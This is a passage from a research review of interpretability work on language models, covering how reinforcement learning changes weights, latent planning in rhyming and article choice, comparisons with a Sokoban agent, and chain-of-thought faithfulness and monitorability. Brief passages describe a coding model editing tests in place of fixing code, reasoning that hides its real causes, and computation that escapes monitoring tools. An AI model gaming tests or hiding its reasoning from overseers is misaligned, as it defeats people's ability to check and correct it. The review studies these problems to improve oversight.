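Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared weights instead of activations. Across ten models and seven training algorithms, reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters and left the rest effectively the same. Runs with different random seeds or training data changed sets of parameters that overlapped more than chance would predict.

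This is weak evidence for selection, because the changed part can still be very large. Five percent of a model with 7 billion parameters is 350 million, far more than a maze agent has in total. The changes also occur in nearly every weight matrix, and within each matrix they span almost all the directions it can represent. Changes this extensive could add a new mechanism. Some of the sparsity may also be due to rounding, because computers store weights with limited precision and reinforcement learning often changes them in very small steps.

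Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, looked at the connections between parts of the network. They compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each, before and after the last stage of training. For each connection from an output $O$ to a later input $H$, they estimated how much the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ would rise without it:

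$$I(O, H) = -\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\, O \rangle$$

In the three pairs that used online reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own fresh attempts, the average size of these scores mostly went up. On one mathematics benchmark, it rose by 7% for DeepSeek-Math and 13% for Mistral when measured over the longest stretch of text analysed. The scores also became more varied and less dominated by a few strong connections. Direct preference optimization, which uses stored answers, did not produce the same consistent increase.

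Zhang and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning makes information flow more redundant and flexible. That is possible, but their scores depend on the gradient of the loss as well as on the activations. The loss measures how little probability the model assigns to its own output, and reinforcement learning can change that probability without creating a new pathway. The rise of about a tenth in the average score also fits a model that uses its existing connections slightly more.

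### Old representations with new effects

Some experiments suggest that the distinction between building and selecting is too simple. Reasoning models often backtrack, or abandon one approach and try another. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward et al., 2025) computed a steering vector for backtracking using only a base model's activations. Adding the vector caused backtracking in the reasoning model trained from that base, but not in the base model itself. The representation existed before the training, but its connection to backtracking was either missing or too weak to produce the behaviour.

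Not every such result can be credited to reinforcement learning, because developers also make reasoning models by distillation, which is supervised training on another model's written reasoning. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. The base model wrote the text, and the researchers added steering vectors for different kinds of reasoning, guided by the reasoning model's behavior. The amount of performance they recovered differed greatly between reinforcement-trained and distilled models, and they concluded that the two kinds of training teach fundamentally different things.

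Training for reasoning may also add subject knowledge. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes small networks that run beside the frozen layers of a base model and learn a sparse approximation of what the training changed. These adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the gain in accuracy. Far more of their features appeared to concern subject knowledge or general language than reasoning. Turning off the features linked to longer answers in the reasoning model shortened its responses and reduced its accuracy only slightly.

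### The base model as a control

All these studies compare a language model after reinforcement learning with a competent earlier version, which lets researchers check whether something they find was already there. They can't make this comparison with a game-playing agent, because it starts as a random network that cannot play. Researchers can save checkpoints of a maze agent and watch when a representation of the cheese appears, but the first checkpoint is mainly useful for showing how much a probe can read from the input alone.

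Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a coding model that seems to represent a plan to edit the tests instead of fixing the program. She can look for the same direction in the base model and steer both models with it. If steering has the same effect in both, reinforcement learning probably didn't create the direction. If the direction is present in both but only affects the trained model, as with backtracking, training changed the connections that use it. If she can't find it in the base model, it may be new, or her tools may have missed it.

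Researchers are developing tools to identify what training changes inside a model. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on several models at once, to compare a base model with versions trained by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its own weights have changed. When the change was a hidden interest in a topic, activated by a secret trigger, answers with the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 without it. But an adapter trained on hidden topics was useless for summarising new knowledge, and the study tested only supervised changes, not reinforcement learning.

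The comparison is also weaker when the earlier model reflects more than pretraining. Du and colleagues, Nagar and Tan, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues all started from instruction-tuned models, so some of what those models had already learned may have come from fine-tuning. The problem is worse for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which was trained partly on R1's outputs, because a strategy that R1 discovered would look like something V3 had from the start.

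The comparisons that track features or strategies through training also cover only small models and, at most, a few thousand steps. They make selection and improvement the best first guess for short runs, but they don't show whether the same is true of a model like Composer 1.5, whose post-training used more compute than its pretraining.

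## Do language models plan in the same way as game-playing agents?

In Sokoban, the player has to push boxes onto marked squares. One agent trained on it, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is a small recurrent convolutional network that makes several internal passes, called ticks, over the board before each move. It learned through reinforcement learning to plan routes for the boxes in advance. A language model produces one token at a time. It might write good text without planning beyond the next token, or it might choose a later word in advance and write toward it. Most of the evidence comes from rhyming couplets, because the second line has to end on a particular sound, so researchers know roughly where to look for a plan.

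### Why predicting a future word is not enough

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning. The first, forward planning, requires the model to have a representation of some word or concept $t$ that causes it to output $t$ at position $n+k$, where $n$ is the last position of the input and $k > 1$. The second, backward planning, requires the same representation to cause the model to write the text before $t$ so that $t$ fits.

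Earlier studies often trained a probe to predict a future token and counted success as evidence of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen give the counterexample of a model that outputs the even numbers in order. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model can compute each number from the previous one. Forward planning, in which a representation of a future token helps produce that token, is also not enough to show a plan. When a model completes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already have an active representation of Austin at the word "Texas", and removing it may prevent the right answer. But the model would write "is" anyway, so the representation does not affect the wording that leads up to "Austin".

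They also checked whether this problem occurs in practice. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which of four common animals would appear. In Llama-3 8B, the probe did well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Llama-3 8B and every other model they tested switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The choice may depend on several tokens at once, in which case changing one of them would have little effect. Even so, the probe's score did not reliably indicate what determined the animal.

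### The rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the best-known example of latent planning in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their main tool was a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and approximates the computation of a model's layers with sparse features. They traced which of its 30 million features led to a given word, then tested this account by changing features in the original model.

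The researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, choosing "rabbit" only at the last word because it fit both the sound and the meaning. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the second line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the line end in "green" by adding a feature for that word, taken from another poem. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect on the ending.

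The rewritten line is evidence of backward planning, because more than the last word changed. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like" in the original line.

This couplet therefore meets both conditions, but it is harder to tell how often Haiku plans. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" produced the intended ending 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their tool may have missed these features in the other poems, or Haiku may sometimes write without planning the ending. They also caution that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they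 try, and that the examples they published are cases where it worked.

### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen used similar transcoders to study five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They started with about the shortest plan their definition allows. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an accountant". It has to output the article first, although the right article depends on the noun.

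In the 14B model, the circuit works roughly as follows. At the word "is", the description of the job activates features for "accountant". The "accountant" features activate features that promote the beginning of that word. Those then activate features that promote "an", so a noun two tokens ahead affects the next token.

The test set had 458 examples, of which 353 needed "a", so a model could score 77% by never writing "an". The two smallest models did this. Recall for "an", meaning how often a model wrote "an" when it was needed, rose with model size and exceeded 0.8 only at 14B. Recall for "a" was above 0.8 in all five models.

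The researchers then changed the planning features directly. When a model had answered correctly, they set the features to zero, which made the right article less likely. When it had failed, they multiplied the features by five, which greatly improved its answers. Both effects occurred almost entirely in the "an" cases, where the model has to overcome its tendency to write "a". Boosting random features did not help. Boosting the planning features also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so these models had much of the necessary mechanism even though they often failed. When they failed, far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded.

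One objection is that this may not be planning. The direction for "accountant" might resemble the direction for "an", so that activating one promotes the other. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the original effect must pass through intermediate features. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word. This is less plausible for a related task, where the model reads that there were five dogs and that four left, and has to write "there is 1". Small models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction without making the verb agree with the result.

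The threshold also varied by task. The 8B model already chose perfectly between "is" and "are". On a Spanish version that used "el" and "la", no model's recall of "la" exceeded 0.6, and the researchers found few planning features. They conclude that the models learn to plan separately for each task and do not have one general planning mechanism.

### How much of the line does the model prepare?

In a longer test, Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics and asked each model for the second line. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but the circuit behind its rhymes acted mostly near the end of the second line. There, features for "near end of line" made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

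The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for a new one. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of each steered line and of the corresponding original line, and had the model finish both while they steered toward the new rhyme. The steered lines differed from the originals but didn't lead into the new rhyme any better. The model was about equally likely to produce it after either, and when the steering stopped, it finished the steered lines with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

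The models showed signs of planning over shorter stretches. Some circuits in the 14B model contained a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features while models continued fragments of simple children's stories. In one case, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of continuations contained the word the amplified feature represented, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding text to fit that word.

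Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a much stronger conclusion, calling implicit planning a universal mechanism that is present from one billion parameters. They tested 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", for example, they computed a steering vector from lines ending in each sound and added it at a single token. After the model wrote the second line, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. If it had written "And stood for years, enduring every" in preparation for "trick", that word should still be a likely ending without the first line. All the models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and steering changed the results much as expected.

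The two tests differ in ways that probably explain part of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues used chance as their baseline, while Hanna and Ameisen used lines written for another rhyme, which is more demanding. A model can also pass Maar and colleagues' test by preparing only the last few words. For example, "Enduring every" strongly suggests "trick", whatever came before it. In Gemma-2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry much of the rhyme's influence, and these usually contributed significantly only toward the end of the line. Together, the two studies provide stronger evidence for planning over a short phrase than over a whole line.

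Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but only Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B showed a pronounced effect at the line break. Steering at the last word is weaker evidence of planning, because it may just change which sound the model has to match. A model that improvises, using that word only when it reaches the rhyme, would change its ending too.

### A plan that the probe finds and the model doesn't use

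In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, linear probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break. The line break's advantage over the first word of the new line also grew with scale. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model.

Ma and Rui then copied activations from a run with a different rhyme and measured how often the ending changed to match it. In Gemma-3 27B, the best patch at the line break produced the other rhyme 63% of the time (95% interval: 48% to 78%). Patching at the line break worked only from about layer 30, where patching at the last word stopped being effective. They traced this shift to five attention heads, which accounted for about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. In Qwen3 32B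 and Llama-3.1 70B, patching at the line break did almost nothing, and the models kept relying on the last word.

The patching rates come from only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate in Gemma ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. But the difference between models is large enough that the small sample and this variation are unlikely to explain it. The lesson from game-playing agents that a model can contain information without using it clearly carries over here, since all three models contained the information but only one used it at that position. The Llama model was more than twice the size of the Gemma model, so parameter count alone does not determine whether a model plans there.

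A smaller Gemma model did not plan on Haiku's couplet. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no feature that both represented "habit" in advance and influenced the words before it. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step. The same model did appear to plan in some programming tasks. When it wrote code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, it added a comma partly because of a feature for the index "1", which it needed later in the line. When the feature was suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed.

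Outside researchers can't repeat the Haiku experiment on the same model, because Anthropic does not release its weights. Haiku is also two years old, and the open models are much less capable than current frontier models, so the existing results don't show how far ahead frontier models plan.

### Compared with Sokoban

A plan for a rhyme has some of the same properties as the Sokoban agent's plan. Researchers can find it in activations, change it and get a different sequence of outputs. The details are less alike:

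| | Sokoban agent | Language models in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| What is planned | The moves of the boxes | Usually one word or rhyme sound |
| How far ahead | The sequence of pushes that solves the level | About eight tokens for a rhyme, two for a noun after an article |
| Revision | Can change the plan on each internal pass | Not directly tested |
| Location | Certain channels, at the squares on the route | The line break or the last word, read by a few attention heads |

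The biggest difference is in what the plan contains. According to Nainani and colleagues' summary of earlier work, the Sokoban agent's activations encode the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle. The "rabbit" features encode only the planned final word, and Haiku works out the words leading up to it as it writes. Nothing in the experiment suggests that "hunger" and "starving" were already represented at the line break.

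There is also little evidence that language models compare alternative plans. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a good planner as "branch-aware", meaning that it keeps several possible futures available and compares them before choosing one. Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active, and suppressing one led it to use the other. This shows that a second candidate was available, but the model could have favoured "rabbit" only because it fits a line about a carrot. Better evidence of a comparison would be a candidate word that becomes less active because the model has computed that no sensible line can end with it.

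Architecture limits how the plan can change. The Sokoban agent updates the same recurrent state on every pass, so it can correct a path it has started to build. In a transformer that writes from left to right, the activations at the line break stay fixed once the model has processed that token. If an unexpected word makes "rabbit" unsuitable halfway through the line, the model has to form a new representation at a later token. Researchers could test this by forcing such a word into the line and looking for a new target, but the rhyming studies mostly changed the plan at the start.

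### Did reinforcement learning teach language models to plan?

The main problem with the comparison is that the two kinds of planning may have different origins. Next-word prediction can teach a model to plan for a rhyme. People who write couplets often choose the rhyming word first and build the line around it, so the earlier words contain clues to the last one. A model that anticipates the rhyme can predict those earlier words better. The Sokoban agent instead learned from reward alone, in a game where an early mistake, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make a level unsolvable.

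Base models provide the best evidence that pretraining is enough for planning. Maar and colleagues could steer rhymes at the line break in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. Hanna and Ameisen found that base versions of Qwen-3 did slightly better on "a" and "an" than the tuned models from their main experiments, but the tuned models did much better on "is" and "are". They attribute these differences to the training data, since the article tasks resemble ordinary text, while the verb tasks require arithmetic, which instruction tuning focuses on.

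Further training seems to improve some planning. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than base models on measures of planning, though they also rhymed better. Nainani and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 2B on 24 programming tasks that the tuned version could solve. The base version solved all 11 tasks in which the tuned version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 in which the tuned version planned. The planning tasks may just be harder, and 13 is a small sample.

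When asked for a formula for the tetrahedral numbers, the base model answered incorrectly. It had features for two competing targets, a "2" that belonged in the right formula and a minus sign that led to a wrong one. Suppressing the minus sign produced the right answer. The tuned model had features only for the "2". Krishnamurthy and colleagues observed something similar in written strategies, where training taught a model which of its existing methods to use. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it. Their comparison treats all the tuning as a single step, so it can't show how much of the refinement, if any, came from reinforcement learning.

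Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting* that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback repeat certain phrases across different answers to the same prompt. They propose that these phrases act as "implicit blueprints" that keep a long answer coherent. But the evidence comes from the models' output probabilities, and the repetition may have a simpler cause. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) gives a theoretical account in which policy gradient, a common training method, keeps reducing the variety of a model's outputs even after the model solves every training problem. A model could repeat phrases for that reason without planning around them.

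None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning creating or strengthening latent planning in a language model. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes training it directly, using reinforcement learning for what it calls "active latent planning". Hanna and Ameisen give a reason to expect reinforcement learning to affect planning. During pretraining, the model receives the correct text so far, even if it would have written something else. If it fails to predict "an", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant" easily. In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, the model has to continue from its mistake and may lose reward for it. This is closer to how the Sokoban agent learns, since it has to play on after a bad push.

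This hypothesis is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by using one fixed dictionary to track planning features through a reinforcement learning run, as Du and colleagues did for mathematics. The task would need to be one where a poor early choice makes a correct final answer impossible, and a control model would need the same amount of supervised training on correct answers. If Hanna and Ameisen are right, the planning features should gain more influence over earlier words in the model trained by reinforcement learning than in the control.

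## What changes when an agent reasons in written text?

The plans for rhymes existed only in activations. A language model trained to reason can also plan in text, writing thousands of words before it answers and reading them back as it goes. The Sokoban agent can think for longer too, but it does so by updating a hidden state, the numbers it carries from one internal pass to the next, so it doesn't leave a record that a person can read.

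### Counting the steps

The standard version of the Sokoban agent, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before each move, so its first move comes after nine layers of computation. Researchers can give it more time by making it stand still for a few steps first. Five of these thinking steps add 45 layers.

A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token it writes, and each token becomes input to the next pass. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a 48-layer model that wrote 4,208 tokens on average when solving hard mathematics problems. The longest chain of computation in an answer of that length is therefore about 202,000 layers (48 × 4,208).

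| | Layers in sequence | Longest stretch without a written token |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3), first move | 9 | 9 |
| DRC(3,3), five thinking steps and a move | 54 | 54 |
| 48-layer language model, one token | 48 | 48 |
| The same model, 4,208 tokens | About 202,000 | 48 |

The layers are not equivalent, since one layer of a large transformer does far more than one layer of a small convolutional network. The right-hand column matters most for interpretability. The Sokoban agent's hidden state never turns into words, so the stretch of unreadable computation grows with thinking time, while in the language model it stays at 48 layers however long the answer is.

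Each written token is also a discrete choice. Suppose the model gives "multiply" a 60% probability and "convert" 40%, then samples "convert". The first layer of the next pass receives that word with no sign that it was the less likely one. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, doesn't have to reduce its hidden state to one choice between passes, so that state has room for two partial routes at once.

A language model keeps some of the computation behind each token it chooses, because attention gives later tokens access to the activations of earlier ones. But layer 31 can use only what layer 30 and below computed at earlier positions, so a result from layer 40 can reach layer 5 of a later token only through the text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use this restriction in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* to argue that a long enough serial computation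 has to pass through the chain of thought.

They measure the longest computation without a readable intermediate step, and they count elementary operations instead of layers, because it isn't obvious what one layer is. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, their upper bound for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

which comes to 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the length would add only 20 operations. For a recurrent network with $L$ layers and activations of width $D$, the bound grows as $(L+T)\log D$, so it rises roughly in proportion to $T$ once the text is long.

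Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect this to planning. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve planning in Markov decision processes, the formal setting of most game-playing agents. They take this to suggest that a language model would struggle to do much planning in one pass. This fits the short plans in the rhyming experiments, but the theorem describes how difficulty grows with problem size and can't be used to work out how large a Sokoban level 48 layers could handle.

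### What counts as a readable step?

The measure depends on which steps we count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies it to a model that revises a whole block of text over up to 48 rounds. If the intermediate drafts count as readable, the bound on the model's depth is 23,571, about 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model. If they don't, its depth is roughly 48 times larger in the worst case.

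*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that developers can apply before training. A step counts as readable if the model learned its outputs from human-understandable data such as text, and if developers have not added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat those outputs as another kind of data. The rule also requires that no gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust weights, pass back through the step.

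The Sokoban agent differs on this last condition. Training can adjust its hidden state directly, through every internal pass, and nothing pushes that state to be understandable to people. Reinforcement learning on a language model can only make sampled tokens more or less likely, and those tokens start with meanings from pretraining. That is a good reason to expect readable reasoning at first, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will stay readable. By design, Sheffield and colleagues' rule gives a model the same depth whether or not reinforcement learning has made its text illegible.

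OpenAI's commercial model GPT-6 Astra now combines the two ways of thinking longer. It writes a chain of thought, and Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that part of the network also uses "recurrent depth". A block of layers runs several times on its own output before the model writes the next token, much as a DRC agent runs several ticks before a move. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Sheffield and colleagues quote his claim that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, Astra is still much closer to an ordinary transformer than to a network that can loop indefinitely.

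### Sentences instead of activations

Researchers can learn a lot about how the Sokoban agent plays, or how a language model writes a couplet, by changing some activations in one forward pass and watching the output. But one pass explains very little of an answer that took 4,208 passes, so Bogdan and colleagues used the sentence as their unit of analysis.

The researchers used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek distilled from R1, so reinforcement learning shaped its reasoning only indirectly. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, for a total of 20 solutions averaging 144 sentences.

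A simple way to measure a sentence's importance is to stop the model before and after it, force an answer each time, and compare the answers. By this measure, sentences with calculations mattered most. But the test doesn't detect when a model settles on the right approach, which can happen long before it can state the right answer.

The researchers' main method lets the model finish. For a sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote some other sentence $T_i$ in its place. The replacement is often a paraphrase, which says little about whether the content mattered, so they kept only cases where a separate text-comparison model rated $T_i$ as dissimilar to $S_i$. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two distributions of final answers:

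$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

Here $A$ is the answer with the original sentence and $A'$ the answer with a replacement. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if $A$ and $A'$ have the same distribution. If 80% of continuations reached 19 with the original sentence and 30% did with the replacement, and the rest reached 20, the importance would be 0.58.

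In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, with only three digits. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the continuations became less and less accurate. Accuracy rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model switched to converting the number to decimal. It got 419,430, which needs 19 bits. It then identified the conflict with its earlier answer, rechecked its arithmetic and explained the error in sentence 66. The forced-answer test does not detect the importance of sentence 13, because the model could not yet give the right answer at that point.

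Across the 20 solutions, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, had more influence than calculations or recalled facts. Once the model had a plan, it was probably going to do many of the calculations anyway.

Bogdan and colleagues then examined the network's attention heads. Some, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Removing these heads hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. The researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The results correlated positively with the resampling results for 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers call these correlations substantial, given how noisy the measures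 are, but the correlations leave most of the variation unexplained. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that did not occur in training.

*Thought Branches* (2025) points out that when researchers remove a sentence containing a key idea, a reasoning model often regenerates the idea later. The paper counts how many times researchers must intervene to keep the idea out, and measures the sentence's importance when its content is absent from the whole solution. Researchers face the same difficulty when they remove a direction from a network's activations and the network has a second copy of the information.

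Resampling is similar to activation patching, since both replace one part of a computation and measure the result. But Bogdan and colleagues developed resampling from earlier work on language models, so it didn't come from research on game-playing agents. A researcher studying a Sokoban agent can reset a level and force a different move, but that only tests the effect of an action. In written reasoning, the intermediate steps are actions too, and a researcher can replace them without access to the network's internals.

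### Does the text state the real reasons?

A sentence in a model's written reasoning can change the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Researchers call reasoning faithful if the written steps correspond to the computation that produced the answer. They can rarely observe that computation directly, so they mostly look for inconsistencies.

A common way to test whether a chain of thought is faithful is to ask the model a question with and without a hint, which is a suggested answer, perhaps attributed to the user. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. The researcher therefore has a known cause to look for, much like the position of the cheese in a maze. "Reasoning models don't always say what they think", a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues, reaches the conclusion in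 its title, and Bogdan and colleagues cite it as a reason not to rely on the text alone.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes another sign of unfaithfulness, in which a model argues for the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, it might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when the rivers are swapped, and justify each answer differently. Models trained to produce long reasoning were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar result from an earlier comparison that included DeepSeek-R1, but that comparison used only hints about the user's opinion on one set of multiple-choice questions.

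For practical oversight, monitorability, which is how well someone can tell from the text what the model is doing and why, matters more than faithfulness. *Lie to Me* cites work that separates the two, because a model can appear faithful in what it writes and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out something important. Monitorability also varied sharply between model families.

In the newest measurements, GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September. Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease as substantial and found across most output lengths. OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from adversarial evaluations, and reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions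 overall. It also concludes that developers need auditing methods beyond the chain of thought.

Neither account shows that the looped layers caused the decrease. Pachocki had said that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would need to compare models with and without the loops after the same training.

The trustworthiness of the text also depends on the task. If a problem needs more serial steps than one forward pass allows, the model has to write some intermediate results into tokens. If a question is easy enough to answer in one pass, the written reasoning may contribute little to the answer. Other things being equal, a chain of thought is therefore better evidence of how the model reached its answer for a long proof than for a multiple-choice question. Even for the proof, the text might omit the reason the model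 chose one approach.

### Concepts the model could put into words

Some of what the text omits is still close to language. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal representations that a model could put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at the same token or later ones, on average over 1,000 prompts:

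$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the model's usual output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Unlike a probe, the lens requires no labeled data.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranked high in its middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the top answer from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

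The researchers checked whether the spider direction also contained some of the "8" by exchanging the answers directly. This took effect later in the network, so the model seemed to use the animal before it had the number. They also split a representation of each intermediate concept into the part they could name with the lens and the rest. Exchanging the nameable part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, although that part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance. Exchanging the rest changed the answer in 28% of prompts, and in 6% when they kept the rest from acting through the nameable part.

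In another rhyming example, after "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the line ended with "morning light" instead, so the change also affected the word before the rhyme.

The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while it copied a sentence about an old painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers. The copied text didn't mention arithmetic, so a reader could not have detected the calculation from it.

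Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. The strongest version of this removal cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions. On GSM8K math problems, the removal hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They infer that writing replaces some of what the model would otherwise hold internally. That is the most plausible reading, but writing out the steps also gives the model more chances to recover from an error, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

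Some computation bypasses these representations. When the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and named a French author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The lens can therefore miss a well-practised computation, including a harmful one, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with the lens would be enough. The lens also shows only concepts that fit in one token, and it lists them without their relations, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs. The researchers could not interpret some of the lists.

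Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model, but the figures above come from Anthropic's models, whose weights outsiders cannot examine. The lens would also be of limited use on a Sokoban agent, because it describes activations in terms of a network's outputs, and a ranking of four moves gives much less information than a ranking of a hundred thousand words.

### When to open the network

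Researchers can read a language model's written reasoning to find out which approaches it considered, in what order, and where it changed course. This takes less work than finding the equivalent in a Sokoban agent, where they had to choose a concept, label boards, train probes and test them with interventions. With a language model, they can read a sentence and form a hypothesis in a minute, but checking it takes more work. Resampling a full 144-sentence solution with 100 continuations per sentence takes about 14,400 runs, though none of them requires access to the weights.

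Tools built for agents that don't reason in text are still necessary for studying influences that a language model doesn't mention, studying what it computes within a single forward pass, and deciding whether a stated reason had any effect. If a coding model writes that it changed a test because the test was faulty, resampling can show whether that sentence affected what followed, but it can't rule out an unstated preference for easy rewards. To check for that, a researcher would need to find a representation of the preference, alter it, and see whether the model's edits change.

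Activation patching needs some adjustment when an agent reasons in written text. On a single pass, a researcher compares one output with another. In a long solution, even a harmless change can alter a sampled word and then the text that follows, so she has to compare many continuations from each condition. She also has to check that the model doesn't write the removed idea back into the text, where it becomes input to later passes.

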